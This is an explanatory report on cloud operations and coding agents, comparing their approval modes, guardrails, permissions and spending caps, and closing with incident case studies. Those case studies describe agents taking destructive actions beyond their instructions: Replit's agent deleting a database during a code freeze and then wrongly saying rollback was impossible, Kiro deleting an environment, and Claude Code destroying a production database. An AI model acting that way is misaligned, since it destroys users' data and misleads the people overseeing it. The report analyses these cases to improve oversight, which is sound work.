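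One such action is adding an index, a lookup structure that lets a database find records without reading the whole table. This is among the safer repairs because an operator can remove the index later. But building it puts extra load on a database that may already be performing poorly, and the database has to update the index with every later write. The agent explains its reasons and the expected effect before the engineer decides. Shivprasad and Mehta don't explain what "validated" involves, so an engineer can't assume that Google has tested the change on a copy of her data.

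The Database Onboarding Agent does less. It asks what an application needs, recommends a type of database, and writes the commands that the customer then uses to create it.

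## Incident agents from Datadog, PagerDuty, Resolve AI and other independent vendors

Several companies that don't own a cloud sell incident agents. Datadog already collects its customers' measurements and logs, and PagerDuty already pages its customers' engineers. Startups such as Resolve AI, Traversal and NeuBird have to connect their agents to tools that other companies run. Most of these products leave the last step of a repair to a person. Datadog is the clearest exception, with an autonomous mode in preview. PagerDuty promised a fully autonomous responder for the second half of 2026, but its documentation describes a much more limited product.

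### Working in someone else's cloud

An independent vendor can't change anything in a customer's AWS or Azure account until the customer gives it credentials. If those credentials are read-only, the agent has to hand its proposed repair to a person. It might recommend a step from a runbook (a written procedure for a known fault) or open a pull request (a proposed code change). A pull request is convenient because the customer's usual tests and reviewers check the change before it is merged, but this can be too slow in an outage.

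AWS gives Ops Agent temporary credentials for one approved operation, so AWS rejects any other operation. When an outside vendor checks approvals in its own software, the cloud provider checks only the vendor's credentials. If those credentials permit more than the approved repair, the provider will also accept commands that nobody approved. Customers can reduce this risk by granting access only for the repairs they expect the agent to make.

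Agents from independent vendors can trace a fault across several clouds and read data held by competitors. Datadog's *Bits AI SRE Pilot Features* describes a preview in which the company's agent queries Splunk and Dynatrace, two rival monitoring products. This advantage is shrinking because Microsoft's agent gained connectors to AWS and Google Cloud in November.

### Datadog's Bits

Datadog's *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate* (July 2025) describes an agent that investigates alerts using monitoring data, documentation and recent releases. When Datadog later made Bits generally available, the company said it "works completely autonomously". At that stage, this mostly meant that Bits could investigate without being asked.

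Bits can now make repairs too, such as rolling back a program in Kubernetes or rebooting a server in AWS. Datadog's *Bits Remediation* describes three modes:

- In manual mode, the engineer copies a suggested command and runs it herself (L1 on Google's scale).
- In one-click mode, she presses Approve in Datadog or Slack, and Bits runs the command (L2).
- In autonomous mode, which is in preview, Bits acts without waiting and records the action for later audit (L3).

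Bits can run a command itself only if a guardrail covers both the action and the resource it would change. A customer who hasn't set up any guardrails can only copy commands. This default is more cautious than Microsoft's, which is Autonomous for incident response.

In one of Datadog's screenshots, Bits proposes the same change to four production clusters, each with its own Approve button. The engineer can try the change on one cluster and see whether it works before approving the rest. This limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but approving all four takes four clicks instead of one.

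Code repairs go through a separate process. When Bits traces a fault to the code, it writes a fix, but by default the engineer creates the pull request. Customers can let Bits open pull requests by itself, though a person still reviews and merges them. For the payment bug, an engineer might approve a rollback to stop the outage and later merge a change that limits the size of the cache.

Bits can also check whether a repair worked. If the engineer asks too soon, it may report "Not resolved yet" because the measurements still include errors from before the repair. Datadog advises waiting and checking again, which is sensible because an engineer who acted on the first answer might make a second change to a service that was already recovering.

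### Approvals that turn into rules

Datadog has a second preview, Bits Infrastructure Operations, which tries to repair common faults before they become incidents. Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan, in *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, give the example of a checkout service that keeps running out of memory, where a team could let Bits raise its memory limit automatically in staging but require approval in production.

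Such a guardrail depends on the tags that customers attach to their resources. If someone copies a staging configuration into production and forgets to change the tag, Bits could change a live service without asking for approval. Staging and production are easy to confuse. In one example, Hsiao and colleagues describe a fault in staging but then say that Bits waits for approval because of the production rule.

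If a team approves the same type of repair several times, Bits suggests changing the guardrail so it can make that repair without approval. This is safer than switching a whole Azure response plan to Autonomous, because the team has already seen the kind of action it would be automating. But an approval only shows that someone accepted the repair, and needing the same repair repeatedly may mean it isn't working.

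Suppose a program leaks 200 megabytes of memory an hour. Raising its memory limit by a gigabyte prevents a crash for about five hours. If Bits keeps raising the limit on its own, the team gets a low-priority report each time, and after 30 hours the program is using six extra gigabytes. Autoscalers have a maximum for this reason. Hsiao and colleagues describe guardrails that restrict the action, the resource and the environment, but they don't mention a cap on the new limit.

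If an operator approves only the change to the live system, the customer's configuration files will still contain the old limit, and the next release may restore it and bring the crashes back. Bits can open a pull request to update the files.

### PagerDuty's Paige

PagerDuty had its SRE Agent in early access by October 2025 and has since renamed it Paige. According to PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)*, the agent reads past incidents, recent changes, runbooks, and logs from tools such as Datadog and AWS CloudWatch. It reads only the first 2,000 characters of an incident note or an alert's custom details, so it could miss a useful line at the end of a long error message.

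Of the five capabilities listed in the documentation, four look up incidents or services and one adds a note to an incident. Repairs happen through incident workflows, which are sequences of steps that the customer has set up in advance. According to Russo (2026) in *SRE Agent Enhancements*, Paige picks the workflow that best fits the incident and explains its choice, and the responder reviews the recommendation and runs the workflow. Paige then confirms that the fix worked and closes the incident.

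This is L2 with a small set of prewritten workflows. Paige may pick the wrong one, but it can't invent a new command during an outage. The safety of each repair depends largely on whoever wrote the workflow, perhaps months earlier. The system is also less useful for unfamiliar faults, because nobody has written workflows for them.

Paige saves what it has learned when an incident is resolved. For the payment bug, a restart at 2 a.m. might clear the alert long enough for the incident to be closed, and Paige could then save the restart as the solution. PagerDuty asks engineers to report which steps failed and lets customers correct the agent's memory, but both measures depend on someone noticing that the fault came back.

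In March 2026 PagerDuty also announced plans for its agent, Paige, to work with AWS's and Microsoft's agents. If Paige asked AWS's agent to change a network route, AWS would presumably still require the operator's separate approval. The operator might review that request less carefully because Paige had already recommended the change.

### The startups

At AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2026, NeuBird introduced a product that gives its agent the job of incident commander, the person who directs the response to a serious outage. The agent brings people in when it needs their judgement. In Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says one customer had a Slack channel of 900 people just to sort incidents.

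On Google's scale, directing a multi-step response is the last function that software takes over, but NeuBird automates it while people may still be approving individual changes. An agent that decides when to ask for human judgement also has a lot of influence over which decisions people see, unless the customer has specified in advance when it must ask.

Ramakrishnan says the agent can find a security patch, build it and help roll it out "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can read a request in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval must be a rule that somebody accepted earlier, and people can review the individual change only afterwards. Speed also has a drawback, as Google's outage of June 2025 showed. Gradual rollouts are slow so that engineers can stop a bad change before it reaches everyone.

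NeuBird is the only one of these vendors with customer figures to examine. IT Brief reports the company's claim that customers cut MTTR by up to 88%. That would shorten a one-hour incident to about seven minutes, but it is the best result rather than a typical one. An electrical manufacturer reduced alert noise by more than 78% and recovered 30% of the hours it spent managing incidents. Alert noise fell much more than hours did, which suggests that most of the work was in real incidents rather than in false or duplicate alerts. At the time, the agent produced diagnoses and recommendations, so these figures are little evidence of how well it would carry out repairs autonomously.

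Traversal concentrates on diagnosis, with agents that find the causes of failures (Dina, *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*, 2026). It announced on 3 November 2026 that it had raised $120 million, bringing its total funding to $173 million (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering*, 2026). Investors evidently value diagnosis highly, even if engineers still make the repairs.

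Two of Traversal's founders come from research on causal machine learning, which tries to distinguish causation from correlation. Palcuie saw Claude confuse the two at Anthropic, when it blamed a surge in demand for a backlog that a failed cache had caused. A causal method would check whether the backlog would have formed with the same demand and a working cache. That is the right question, but answering it during an outage requires a good model of how the customer's services affect each other.

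Resolve AI makes the broadest claim, describing itself as "the AI for running and operating software in production" in an August announcement about a new president (Resolve AI, 2026). Running software includes changing it, but the description doesn't specify whether a person must approve the changes. Buyers would need to settle this question before granting the agent more than read access.

| | Datadog Bits | PagerDuty Paige | NeuBird |
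|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Introduced in July 2025 | Early access by October 2025, as SRE Agent | Incident Command in December 2026 |
| Reads | Monitoring data, documentation, recent releases | Logs, runbooks, past incidents, recent changes | Alerts and a live map of how services relate |
| Can change | Kubernetes and (in preview) AWS resources, and code through pull requests | Incident records, and whatever a stored workflow changes | Software, by building patches and helping to roll them out |
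| Approval | A person copies or approves the command, unless a guardrail allows the action (preview) | A person runs the workflow | The customer's own approvals and policies |
| Customer results | Praise without figures | Praise without figures | MTTR down by "up to 88%", a company figure |

The praise for Datadog and PagerDuty doesn't show how well their agents repair anything. An engineer at DelightRoom says in Datadog's *Bits Investigation* that MTTR has "improved significantly", but gives no before-and-after figures. PagerDuty's customer TELUS praises a different agent, which takes notes during incidents.

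### Deadlines for full autonomy

PagerDuty, a listed company, told investors and customers on 12 March 2026 that its agent would be available in early access as a "virtual responder" in the second quarter and as a "Fully Autonomous Responder" in the second half of the year. It included the usual warning that such dates aren't guarantees.

PagerDuty released its virtual responder, but with a more modest role than it had announced. The company had said that the agent could diagnose a fault "before a human is ever awakened", and PagerDuty's *The Path to Autonomous Operations* presented it as an answer to the 3 a.m. wake-up call. According to the October documentation, customers can add the agent, Paige, to the list of people to page, and it then investigates in parallel with the on-call engineer. The engineer may get a diagnosis sooner but is probably still woken up.

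PagerDuty's pages also conflict on the feature's release status. In August, Russo described one way of starting the agent automatically, through an incident workflow, as generally available, but the October documentation still listed it as early access.

There is less evidence of the fully autonomous responder. The October documentation describes no repair that runs without a person. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *PagerDuty launches Paige AI agent & PD Labs in ANZ* that Paige, which PagerDuty launched under its new name in November, was designed to help fix incidents with human approval or "autonomously in lower-risk situations". This could be a reduced form of the promised feature, but the report doesn't define a lower-risk situation. PagerDuty has until the end of December to meet its own deadline, and early access for some customers would be enough.

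Other vendors talk about autonomy but set no deadline that anyone can check. In January, Dynatrace (2026) announced agents that would help customers "drive fully autonomous outcomes". NeuBird launched an "autonomous production operations agent". Ramakrishnan told VentureBeat that incident management was "so old school" because AI would prevent incidents altogether, although NeuBird's December product is for managing incidents.

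Honeycomb (2026), another monitoring company, was more cautious when it introduced its agents in November. It advertises that they work towards goals set by the customer's team and "act only within set limits". Datadog's guardrails take the same approach. They are easier to evaluate than a promise of full autonomy because a customer can read the rules and see which repairs still need her approval.

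## Agents that provision infrastructure and cut cloud bills

Waiting for approval does more harm during an outage than when an agent is creating a database or looking for savings. Even so, vendors don't always keep approval longest for this less urgent work. AWS lets software delete a customer's unused disks on a schedule without requiring approval, although its Ops Agent won't delete anything even when a person approves.

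### Infrastructure as code

Many companies describe their infrastructure in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A file lists the resources the company wants, such as four servers, a database and the network between them. A tool such as Pulumi or HashiCorp's Terraform compares the file with a record of what already exists and lists the changes needed to make the two match. This list is called a plan in Terraform and a preview in Pulumi. A person reads and accepts it, and then the tool makes the changes. Teams usually keep the file with their other code, so a colleague can also review each edit in a pull request.

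The plan is important because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose an engineer changes three lines in the file for the payment service:

| Edit to the file | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Servers: from 4 to 6 | Create two servers |
| Disk size: from 100 to 200 gigabytes | Enlarge the disk in place |
| Database encryption: from off to on | Create a new, empty database and delete the old one |

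Some databases can't be encrypted after they are created, so the tool has to replace them. In the file, the encryption edit looks like a harmless security improvement, and only the plan shows the deletion. Pulumi's *Neo code reviews* describes the same limitation in ordinary code-review agents, which see the edit but not the preview or the current state of the infrastructure.

An agent can write the file, comment on the plan or apply the plan. The last step most needs approval, and the approver has better information than during most incidents because the tool works out the changes before making any of them. But the approver could still skim a long plan and miss one deletion among 300 harmless updates.

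### Pulumi Neo

Pulumi's agent, Neo, can do all three jobs. Pulumi's *Neo's permissions model* describes three approval modes, which differ in what Neo must ask about:

| Mode | Run a preview | Open a pull request | Apply the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Balanced | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| Auto | Acts | Acts | Acts |

Balanced mode seems the most sensible for everyday work. The extra approvals in Review mode mostly add clicks, because a preview changes nothing and a colleague can reject a pull request. Pulumi's *Neo Gets Smarter* justifies having several modes by noting that the same action can carry different risks, and that a new development environment needs less scrutiny than a change to shared infrastructure.

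A separate setting makes Neo read-only. Pulumi recommends combining it with Auto, so that Neo works unattended and produces a pull request instead of a production change. This doesn't fully protect production, because read-only mode blocks changes only in Pulumi's own hosted service. Neo can still open any credential store the user has access to and use those credentials to reach the company's cloud accounts. Pulumi instructs Neo not to modify anything there, but a language model may not follow its instructions. A customer who wants a firm limit has to give Neo read-only cloud credentials.

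Neo has no identity of its own and can do whatever the person who started the task can do in Pulumi. If an administrator asks for a small change to a test server, Neo gets the administrator's full access unless the task runs under a narrower role. Pulumi is still introducing that option for its more expensive editions. Pulumi checks access continuously, so if the user loses a permission during a task, Neo loses it too.

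Scheduled tasks run in Auto mode with read-only access by default, but an organisation can override Pulumi's defaults. If it changes only the permission setting, so that Neo has the full access of whoever scheduled the task, the tasks may still run in Auto and could change production overnight without anyone's approval. Administrators should check both settings together.

Neo also reviews pull requests. According to Pulumi's *Code reviews*, it reads the preview and comments on the lines that need attention, but it doesn't block the merge. It skips pull requests opened by bots, which probably includes its own, since Neo opens them through a shared Pulumi app. The human reviewer would then be the only check on Neo's code, although an agent's opinion of its own work is weak evidence anyway.

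In Plan Mode, Neo researches a task and agrees on an approach with the user before starting. Pulumi suggests using this agreement as the main control before Neo works without step-by-step oversight. The plan is only Neo's account of what it intends to do, whereas the preview is the tool's calculation of what will change. Mehta's objection to approving an agent's overall plan also applies, since Neo could depart from the plan later. Customers can require approval of both the plan and the preview, and they probably should for production changes.

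### Google's pre-approved designs

In Google's Application Design Center, a user describes an application in plain language, and the Gemini Cloud Assist agent turns the description into a diagram and a Terraform file that is ready to deploy. Bachman and Envid explain that a company's platform team can offer developers a catalogue of pre-approved templates and add its own Terraform modules.

With a template, the platform team approves a class of designs once instead of examining each deployment. This works well for security settings, which should be the same every time. It does less to control cost, since a developer could deploy fifty copies of an approved design or use far larger machines than it needs. The team would have to limit the sizes in the template or cap the project's spending.

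### Savings ranked by how easily an operator can undo them

Companies mainly reduce cloud bills in four ways. They shrink oversized servers, delete idle resources, and commit to paying for a certain amount of use for one or three years in return for a discount. They also move work to interruptible machines, which are cheaper because the provider may take them back at short notice.

| Saving, easiest to undo first | How to undo it | What a mistake can cost |
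|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Restore the old size, often with a restart | Slow responses or crashes in the meantime |
| Interruptible machines | Move the work back to ordinary machines | Any work lost in an interruption |
| Deleting idle resources | Restore from a copy, if one exists | All the data, if there is no copy |
| One- or three-year commitment | Usually wait until it ends | Payments for capacity nobody uses |

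Deletion's place in this ranking depends on whether there is a good copy of what was deleted. If there is, deletion is almost as easy to reverse as resizing, but otherwise it can be worse than a bad commitment, which has a known maximum cost.

### AWS Compute Optimizer

AWS's Compute Optimizer recommends savings on servers, disks, databases, functions and software licences (AWS, *Getting Started*). Since November 2025, it has also been able to apply some of these recommendations automatically through automation rules (AWS, 2025). These rules can only upgrade a disk to a newer type, or copy and then delete a disk that no server is using. A person must act on all other recommendations.

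A disk counts as unused if it hasn't been attached to a server for at least 32 days. Before deleting it, Compute Optimizer takes a snapshot, a stored copy of its contents. Customers can first apply these actions by hand, up to ten at a time according to AWS, and then write a rule that runs daily, weekly or monthly. They can restrict the rule by region or tag, for example to development systems, and preview which disks it would affect. AWS warns that a rule without criteria applies all the actions selected for it, and advises starting with test systems and a weekly or monthly schedule.

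A company's central account can set rules for disks in other accounts that have automation switched on. People in those accounts can see these rules but can't edit them, though they can still protect a disk with an exclusion tag. AWS's *ComputeOptimizerAutomationServiceRolePolicy* denies the automation permission to modify or delete any disk with that tag, even if someone writes a careless rule.

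To reverse a deletion, Compute Optimizer creates a new disk from the snapshot. AWS notes that the new disk keeps users' tags but has a different identifier. Reversal fails if somebody has deleted the snapshot, which is a real danger in a company trying to save money because old snapshots are an obvious next thing to delete. Since February 2026, AWS has tagged each snapshot with the event that created it, so operators can recognise the ones worth keeping.

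These precautions probably explain why AWS automates deletion here but forbids it in Ops Agent. Compute Optimizer can delete only one kind of resource, after a long wait, and always makes a copy. Ops Agent, if it were allowed to, might delete almost anything in the middle of an incident. AWS does not always require a copy, since the snapshot is optional in another AWS procedure that customers can run to delete unused disks.

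Outdated configuration files can undo these savings, just as they can undo repairs by Datadog's Bits. If a Terraform or Pulumi file still lists the deleted disk, the next plan may propose creating an empty one to replace it.

### AWS FinOps Agent and Flexera

AWS (2026) released a preview of FinOps Agent in June. FinOps is the usual term for managing cloud spending. The agent investigates unexpected costs, presents Compute Optimizer's recommendations and opens tickets for engineers. In this role it works at L1, and people make the changes that save money.

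AWS arranges its cost tools in four tiers, from read-only analysis to "autonomy with boundaries". But the tasks in the most autonomous tier are monitoring, reporting and opening tickets, which are much less drastic than the deletions two tiers below. AWS also gives an example in which the agent deletes an idle disk and restores it from a snapshot, which goes further than the launch announcement. Customers should check the agent's permissions rather than rely on the tier.

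Google's equivalent monitors for unusual costs and links them to causes such as new resources, autoscaling or price changes. Its role is more clearly limited, since Bachman and Envid describe it as alerting the customer rather than cutting costs itself.

Some independent products go further than Amazon's. Flexera's *AWS Rightsize EC2 Instances policy replaced the AWS Rightsize Compute Instances policy* describes a rule that measures processor and memory use over a set number of days, then can automatically shrink underused servers and terminate idle ones. Termination is riskier than shrinking, which is easy to reverse, because a standby server looks idle until the main server fails. Operators would do well to automate shrinking but require human approval for termination.

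### An idle disk and a three-year commitment

This example, with invented prices, shows why a company might automate one saving and leave another to a person. An accounting team has a 500-gigabyte disk that costs $40 a month, and attaches it to a server only at the end of each quarter. After 32 days unattached, the disk matches a rule that runs weekly, and Compute Optimizer takes a snapshot of the disk and deletes it. The snapshot costs $10 a month, so the company saves $30 a month.

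At the end of the quarter, the team's script can't find the disk. An engineer looks up the event, reverses it and puts the new identifier in the script, which takes perhaps an hour or two. The team can add the exclusion tag to prevent a repeat. If the company has 200 disks like this one and the rule is wrong about two of them, the company still saves nearly $6,000 a month.

Now suppose the same company runs servers that cost $10 an hour at ordinary prices, and AWS offers them for $6 an hour with a three-year commitment. Three years is 26,280 hours, so the company would owe $157,680 and save $105,120 if it used the servers throughout. If it redesigned the service after a year and had no other use for the capacity, it would have paid $157,680 for something that would have cost $87,600 without the commitment, a loss of $70,080. In general:

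break-even share of the term = 1 − discount

With a 40% discount, the company has to use the servers for 60% of the three years, or nearly 22 months, before the commitment pays off. Past measurements can't show whether it will use them that long, because that depends on company plans that an agent may know nothing about, such as changing providers or closing a product.

Delaying the purchase costs little by comparison, since it forgoes $96 in savings a day, or under $3,000 over a month. AWS's Purchase Analyzer simulates how a commitment would affect costs and utilisation before the customer buys. An agent could run the simulation and prepare the case for a person, who would make the purchase.

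The company should also resize these servers before committing to a level of spending. If an agent resized them afterwards so that they needed only $5 an hour of ordinary capacity, the company would still pay the committed $6. This is another reason not to let separate agents pursue each saving independently.

### Spending limits

Approval covers one purchase at a time, whereas a spending limit caps the total. Many companies have only a billing alert. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) describes an alert emailed at midnight on a Saturday, after which the charges continue until someone reads it on Monday. At $200 an hour, an agent would spend about $11,000 by nine on Monday morning.

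AWS and Google introduced firmer spending limits in 2026. Google's limit has been in public preview since July and lets a customer cap one service within one project. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks further chargeable use until a person lifts the cap, but deletes nothing. AWS announced its limit in September and has so far made it available only to some customers. It pauses a whole project, and must be set to at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. Heaton points out that a cap is a choice between two failures, a stopped service or a growing bill. AWS designed its limit for experiments and test systems, where stopping is usually the better choice, but a shop on its busiest day would usually rather pay the larger bill.

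Google's caps don't stop payments on commitments the customer has already made, so a monthly cap is poor protection against an agent that is allowed to buy commitments. The customer needs to withhold that permission.

Agents also cost money to run, because each step sends a request to a language model. Goldstuck (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent* Garman's view that unpredictable AI bills are holding back autonomous agents. Bedrock, the AWS service that provides models to customers, used to have no per-user spending cap. AWS re:Post's *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock* explains how customers could build their own. The cheaper of its two versions relied on billing data about an hour old, so an agent could overspend for about an hour before being blocked.

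Bedrock Gateway, which AWS announced on 1 December 2026 as a preview for selected customers, checks the budget before each request. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, administrators can set a dollar limit for a user, a group or an IAM role, and requests over the limit never reach a model. Each response shows how much of the budget is left, and AWS logs every change to a limit. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, instead describes administrators blocking requests once a limit is reached, which would let spending continue when no administrator is available. AWS's Chinese-language announcement, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, supports the automatic version.

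To limit one agent, a customer should give it a role that no other program uses. That role must not include permission to raise the limit. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director at AWS, stating the principle at re:Invent: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

AWS also announced smart routing, which sends simpler requests to cheaper models. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports savings of up to 50% compared with using the strongest model for everything. A customer that already sends some of its work to cheaper models would save less. For example, a company that sends half its work to a model at a fifth of the price already pays only 60% of what it would pay to use the strongest model for everything, so getting down to 50% would cut its current bill by 17%.

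The Gateway limits what an agent spends on models, which may be a tiny part of what the agent can cost. A provisioning agent could use one request costing a few cents to create servers that cost thousands of dollars a day. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a control better suited to agents that make purchases. A policy outside the agent's code adds up spending during a session and blocks the next purchase if the total is too high. Operators still need to limit the servers themselves, with quotas on how many an agent can create or a cap on the project.

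A limit on model spending is also a problem for agents that repair systems. Severe outages take more investigation than minor ones, so an agent is most likely to run out of budget when engineers need it most, possibly partway through a repair. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the incident agent a separate, generous budget and setting the alert to page someone who is allowed to raise it.

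## Outages and deletions caused by automation and agents

Automation that changes live systems without human approval was causing outages well before companies gave that job to language models. Even now, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The incidents traced to agents are smaller, though two of them nearly destroyed an organisation's data permanently. They involved coding agents with access to production systems, not the operations products that AWS, Microsoft and Google sell, but a coding agent with a cloud credential can delete a database just as easily as an operations agent can.

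### DynamoDB, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025 Pacific time, AWS's own automation deleted the address record for DynamoDB in its Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. The automation was conventional software and did not use a language model.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of load balancers that can handle the request. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep these records current. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so that updates continue if one fails. Nobody approves individual updates, which would be impractical because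 a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

The fault was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two programs happen to act in a particular order. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. When it finished, it deleted any plans much older than its own. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
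|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets stuck retrying | Idle | 99 |
| 2 | Still retrying | Applies plan 140 | 140 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting old plans | 100 |
| 4 | Finished | Deletes plan 100 | None |

The last step left DynamoDB's record empty and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation couldn't repair the record. Engineers traced the outage to DNS after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the first errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* points out that AWS doesn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow.

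Most of the outage came after that repair. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, but the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several mitigations before limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management machines.

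A second automated system then made the outage worse. Health checks began failing on working load balancers because the checking system had brought new servers into use before their network configuration arrived. The software then took healthy capacity out of service until engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., over 14 hours after it began. CU Boulder (2025) reports that it disrupted services including Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit.

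Prior approval probably wouldn't have prevented this. Plan 140 was correct, plan 100 had been correct when the Planner wrote it, and deleting old plans is routine cleanup. To catch the problem, an approver would have had to know that plan 100 had gone live again moments earlier, and a program can check that more reliably than a person.

An approval is also a check made before the action, so it can go out of date just as the slow Enactor's check did. If an engineer approves restarting a server, and a colleague moves all the traffic onto that server before the restart runs, the restart will take the service down even though the approval was reasonable when she gave it. Google's Actus gateway, which looks for conflicting actions, guards against this better than an approval button does.

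AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It didn't announce a new human approval step for either system.

### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*).

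Two approvals could have stopped the change. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before every action, and such a change would normally need a second person's approval. Employees told the Financial Times that the engineers had not required the second approval, and that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. According to *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), an AWS spokesperson added that the engineer had broader privileges than they thought.

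The Financial Times and Amazon accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The Financial Times had already reported that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer working by hand could also have deleted it, but would first have had to judge that deletion was the right step. Amazon's explanation of "user error, not AI error" therefore accounts for the permissions that made the deletion possible, but not for Kiro's decision to delete.

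AWS wouldn't disclose what Kiro asked or how the engineer answered, so it is harder to tell whether prior approval failed or was missing. The engineer may have approved a request that specified the deletion, approved a vague request to clean up the environment, or turned off approval requests. In all three cases, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. So would a ban on deleting resources, like the one AWS later built into Ops Agent.

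AWS responded with staff training and mandatory peer review "for production access". Amazon doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews each change or only who gets access to production.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

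### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, called a review meeting. He wrote in his briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to another Financial Times story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported this sign-off as a new requirement.

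Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Treadwell may have been restating an existing rule, or Amazon may have dropped the idea, but it would be a mistake to cite the rule as settled policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document and found that someone had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents.

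Amazon accepts that AI tooling played a part in one of the incidents under review. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is a failure at L1 on Google's scale, the level at which people make every change. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake if they remembered that the wiki was out of date, but might have approved it if they relied on the same wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the error have a "broader impact than it should have", so part of the remedy is to limit how much a single change can affect, whoever approves it.

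The team that runs Kiro's service now uses an agent to investigate incidents but leaves the decisions to engineers. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. In one case, the agent diagnosed the problem less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the on-call engineer chose the next step in one sentence.

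### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent, which builds software from users' instructions, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

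Lemkin had clearly asked for prior approval, but his rule was only text in the agent's instructions, and Replit had no control outside the model to enforce it. The agent had access to the production database, so its command ran. Lemkin would have had a chance to stop the deletion if Replit's software had held the command until he approved it.

The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself, and Vanlightly adds that he did it by running the rollback anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. After a deletion like this, an operator should test the recovery options directly instead of asking the agent that caused the damage. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" isn't reliable evidence either, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without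 access to the real cause.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system, and offer a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss changes without touching live code. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion even if Lemkin had given no instructions. Planning-only mode enforces an instruction to ask first, but only if users remember to switch it on.

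### A deletion with the owner watching, February 2026

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the production systems of an online course platform while the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, was supervising the agent. Grigorev explains how this happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving another website to AWS, and Claude advised him to keep it separate from the platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

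Grigorev had left the state file, Terraform's record of what already exists, on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why there were so many, and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old state file. He didn't notice when Claude replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then proposed using Terraform's destroy command, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the state file now listed the real platform, and the command removed the database, the network and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including 1,943,200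 rows in one table. Its automatic snapshots also disappeared.

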